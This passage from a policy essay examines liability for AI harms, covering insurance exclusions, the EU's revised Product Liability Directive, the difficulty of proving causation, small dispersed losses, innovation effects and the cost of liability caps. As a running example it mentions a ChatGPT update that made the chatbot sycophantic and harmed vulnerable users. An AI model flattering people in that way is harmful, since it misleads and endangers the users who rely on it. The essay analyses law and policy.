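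Allen mainly worries that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption, but it also affects third parties. If a small firm's AI agent damages another business and the firm's policy excludes AI, the victim may win in court and still collect very little. The exclusions make more companies judgment-proof, which strengthens the case for compulsory cover at a time when cover is getting harder to buy.

### Europe treats software as a product

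In the San Francisco lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI disputes that the chatbot is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside any commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

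A person injured by a defective product does not have to show that its maker was careless. Under the new rules, the developer of an AI system can also be liable for a defect that appears after release, if it comes from an update or from a failure to supply a necessary security update. An update like the one that made ChatGPT sycophantic could lead to a claim even if the original version had no defect. Courts deciding whether a system is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning.

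The Directive also makes cases easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise. The Directive also removes member states' option to cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries at €70 million or more, so victims can recover their full losses.

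The Directive lets bystanders claim as well as users, but only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A relative of someone killed by a chatbot's deluded user could bring a claim, though proving the link between the chatbot and the death would still be hard. A company such as Hugging Face could not. Invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own, so most of the women in Grok's images, or an applicant whom a hiring tool had unfairly rejected, would have to rely on other laws. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI harms caused by carelessness.

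The Directive also does not require companies to buy insurance. It makes victims more likely to win in court, so a solvent company stands to lose more, but a small developer can still cause more harm than it can pay for.

### Weak proof and small losses

Even a victim who does not have to prove carelessness must show that the product caused the harm, which in US civil courts generally means showing that it more likely than not did. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ChatGPT's sycophantic update harmed 3,500 of 350,000 vulnerable users. If statistics were the only evidence, each of the 350,000 could show only a 1% probability that the update had harmed them, and OpenAI would pay nothing to any of them, including the 3,500 it had harmed.

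Individual cases often have better evidence. A chat log records what the model told someone before an injury, while most victims of air pollution have less evidence about the factory upwind. But the log doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Proof is harder when the injury comes from someone else's violence. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The province may have to show both that OpenAI should have reported the activity and that a report would have prevented the shooting.

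Small losses are a separate problem. If a faulty AI agent costs a million people $200 each, the total is $200 million, but none of them will pay a lawyer to recover $200. They could sue as a group, as the applicants in the Workday case have done, unless they are customers who agreed to settle disputes one by one in private arbitration. Third parties usually have not signed such an agreement. An attorney general can also sue without gathering a group. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, a state could seek more than the victims had lost, which would partly make up for cases that nobody brings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

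Compulsory insurance may help victims get paid, but it would not solve either problem and could encourage more lawsuits. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that on balance favours such insurance where developers have little capital, notes that insurance can change the behaviour of claimants and courts as well as companies. If juries award more because they know an insurer will pay, premiums will rise even though the product has not become more dangerous.

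### Innovation and the price of a cap

Companies often warn that liability will stop them from developing new products. Research on other industries suggests that the effect depends on how large the liability costs are and who pays them. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied large US manufacturers. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more spending on research, probably because companies looked for safer designs. Research spending fell only when liability costs were very high.

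Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found evidence for both effects in medicine. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they studied US states that limited what patients could win by suing doctors and hospitals. Inventors then patented fewer medical devices, apparently because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that would protect them from lawsuits.

Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), however, found a case in which liability risk reduced innovation. Around 1990, a small company that made jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more defending them than it had earned from selling the material. Large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell sharply. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of such materials from most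 of these suits.

AI has a similar supply chain. If a small firm builds a medical agent on a large developer's model and then goes bankrupt, its victims will seek compensation from the developer, and the developer may stop selling to medical firms. This is a reason to require the small firm to carry insurance, so that victims have someone else to claim from. It is a weaker reason to shield the developer from all liability, because a model's developer, unlike DuPont, which could not have redesigned the implants, can often correct the fault that caused the harm and may be the only company that can.

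A cap on liability is the most direct way to calm such fears, but the damage from an accident can far exceed it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese government put the bill for compensation and decontamination at well over $100 billion, several times the $16 billion that the US Price-Anderson scheme could raise. A cap is a subsidy because it saves operators from paying the full bill for the worst accidents, but economists disagree about its size. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated it at about $22 million per reactor each year under the rules then in force. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. Because these estimates for reactors differ by a factor of nearly ten, nobody can be confident about the value of a cap for AI.

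In the shared-fault example, suppose the company had to insure itself fully up to a cap of $500 million. Its insurer would pay the first half of a $1 billion loss and the victims would bear the rest, an expected $5 million a year if the annual chance of failure is 1%. A government could remove the subsidy by promising to pay that second half and charging the company $5 million a year. To set the fee, it would have to know that the chance of failure was 1% and not 0.1% or 5%. Trout would ask experts, including the developers, for their estimates and reward honest answers. A developer whose fee depended on the result would still have a reason to underestimate the risk.
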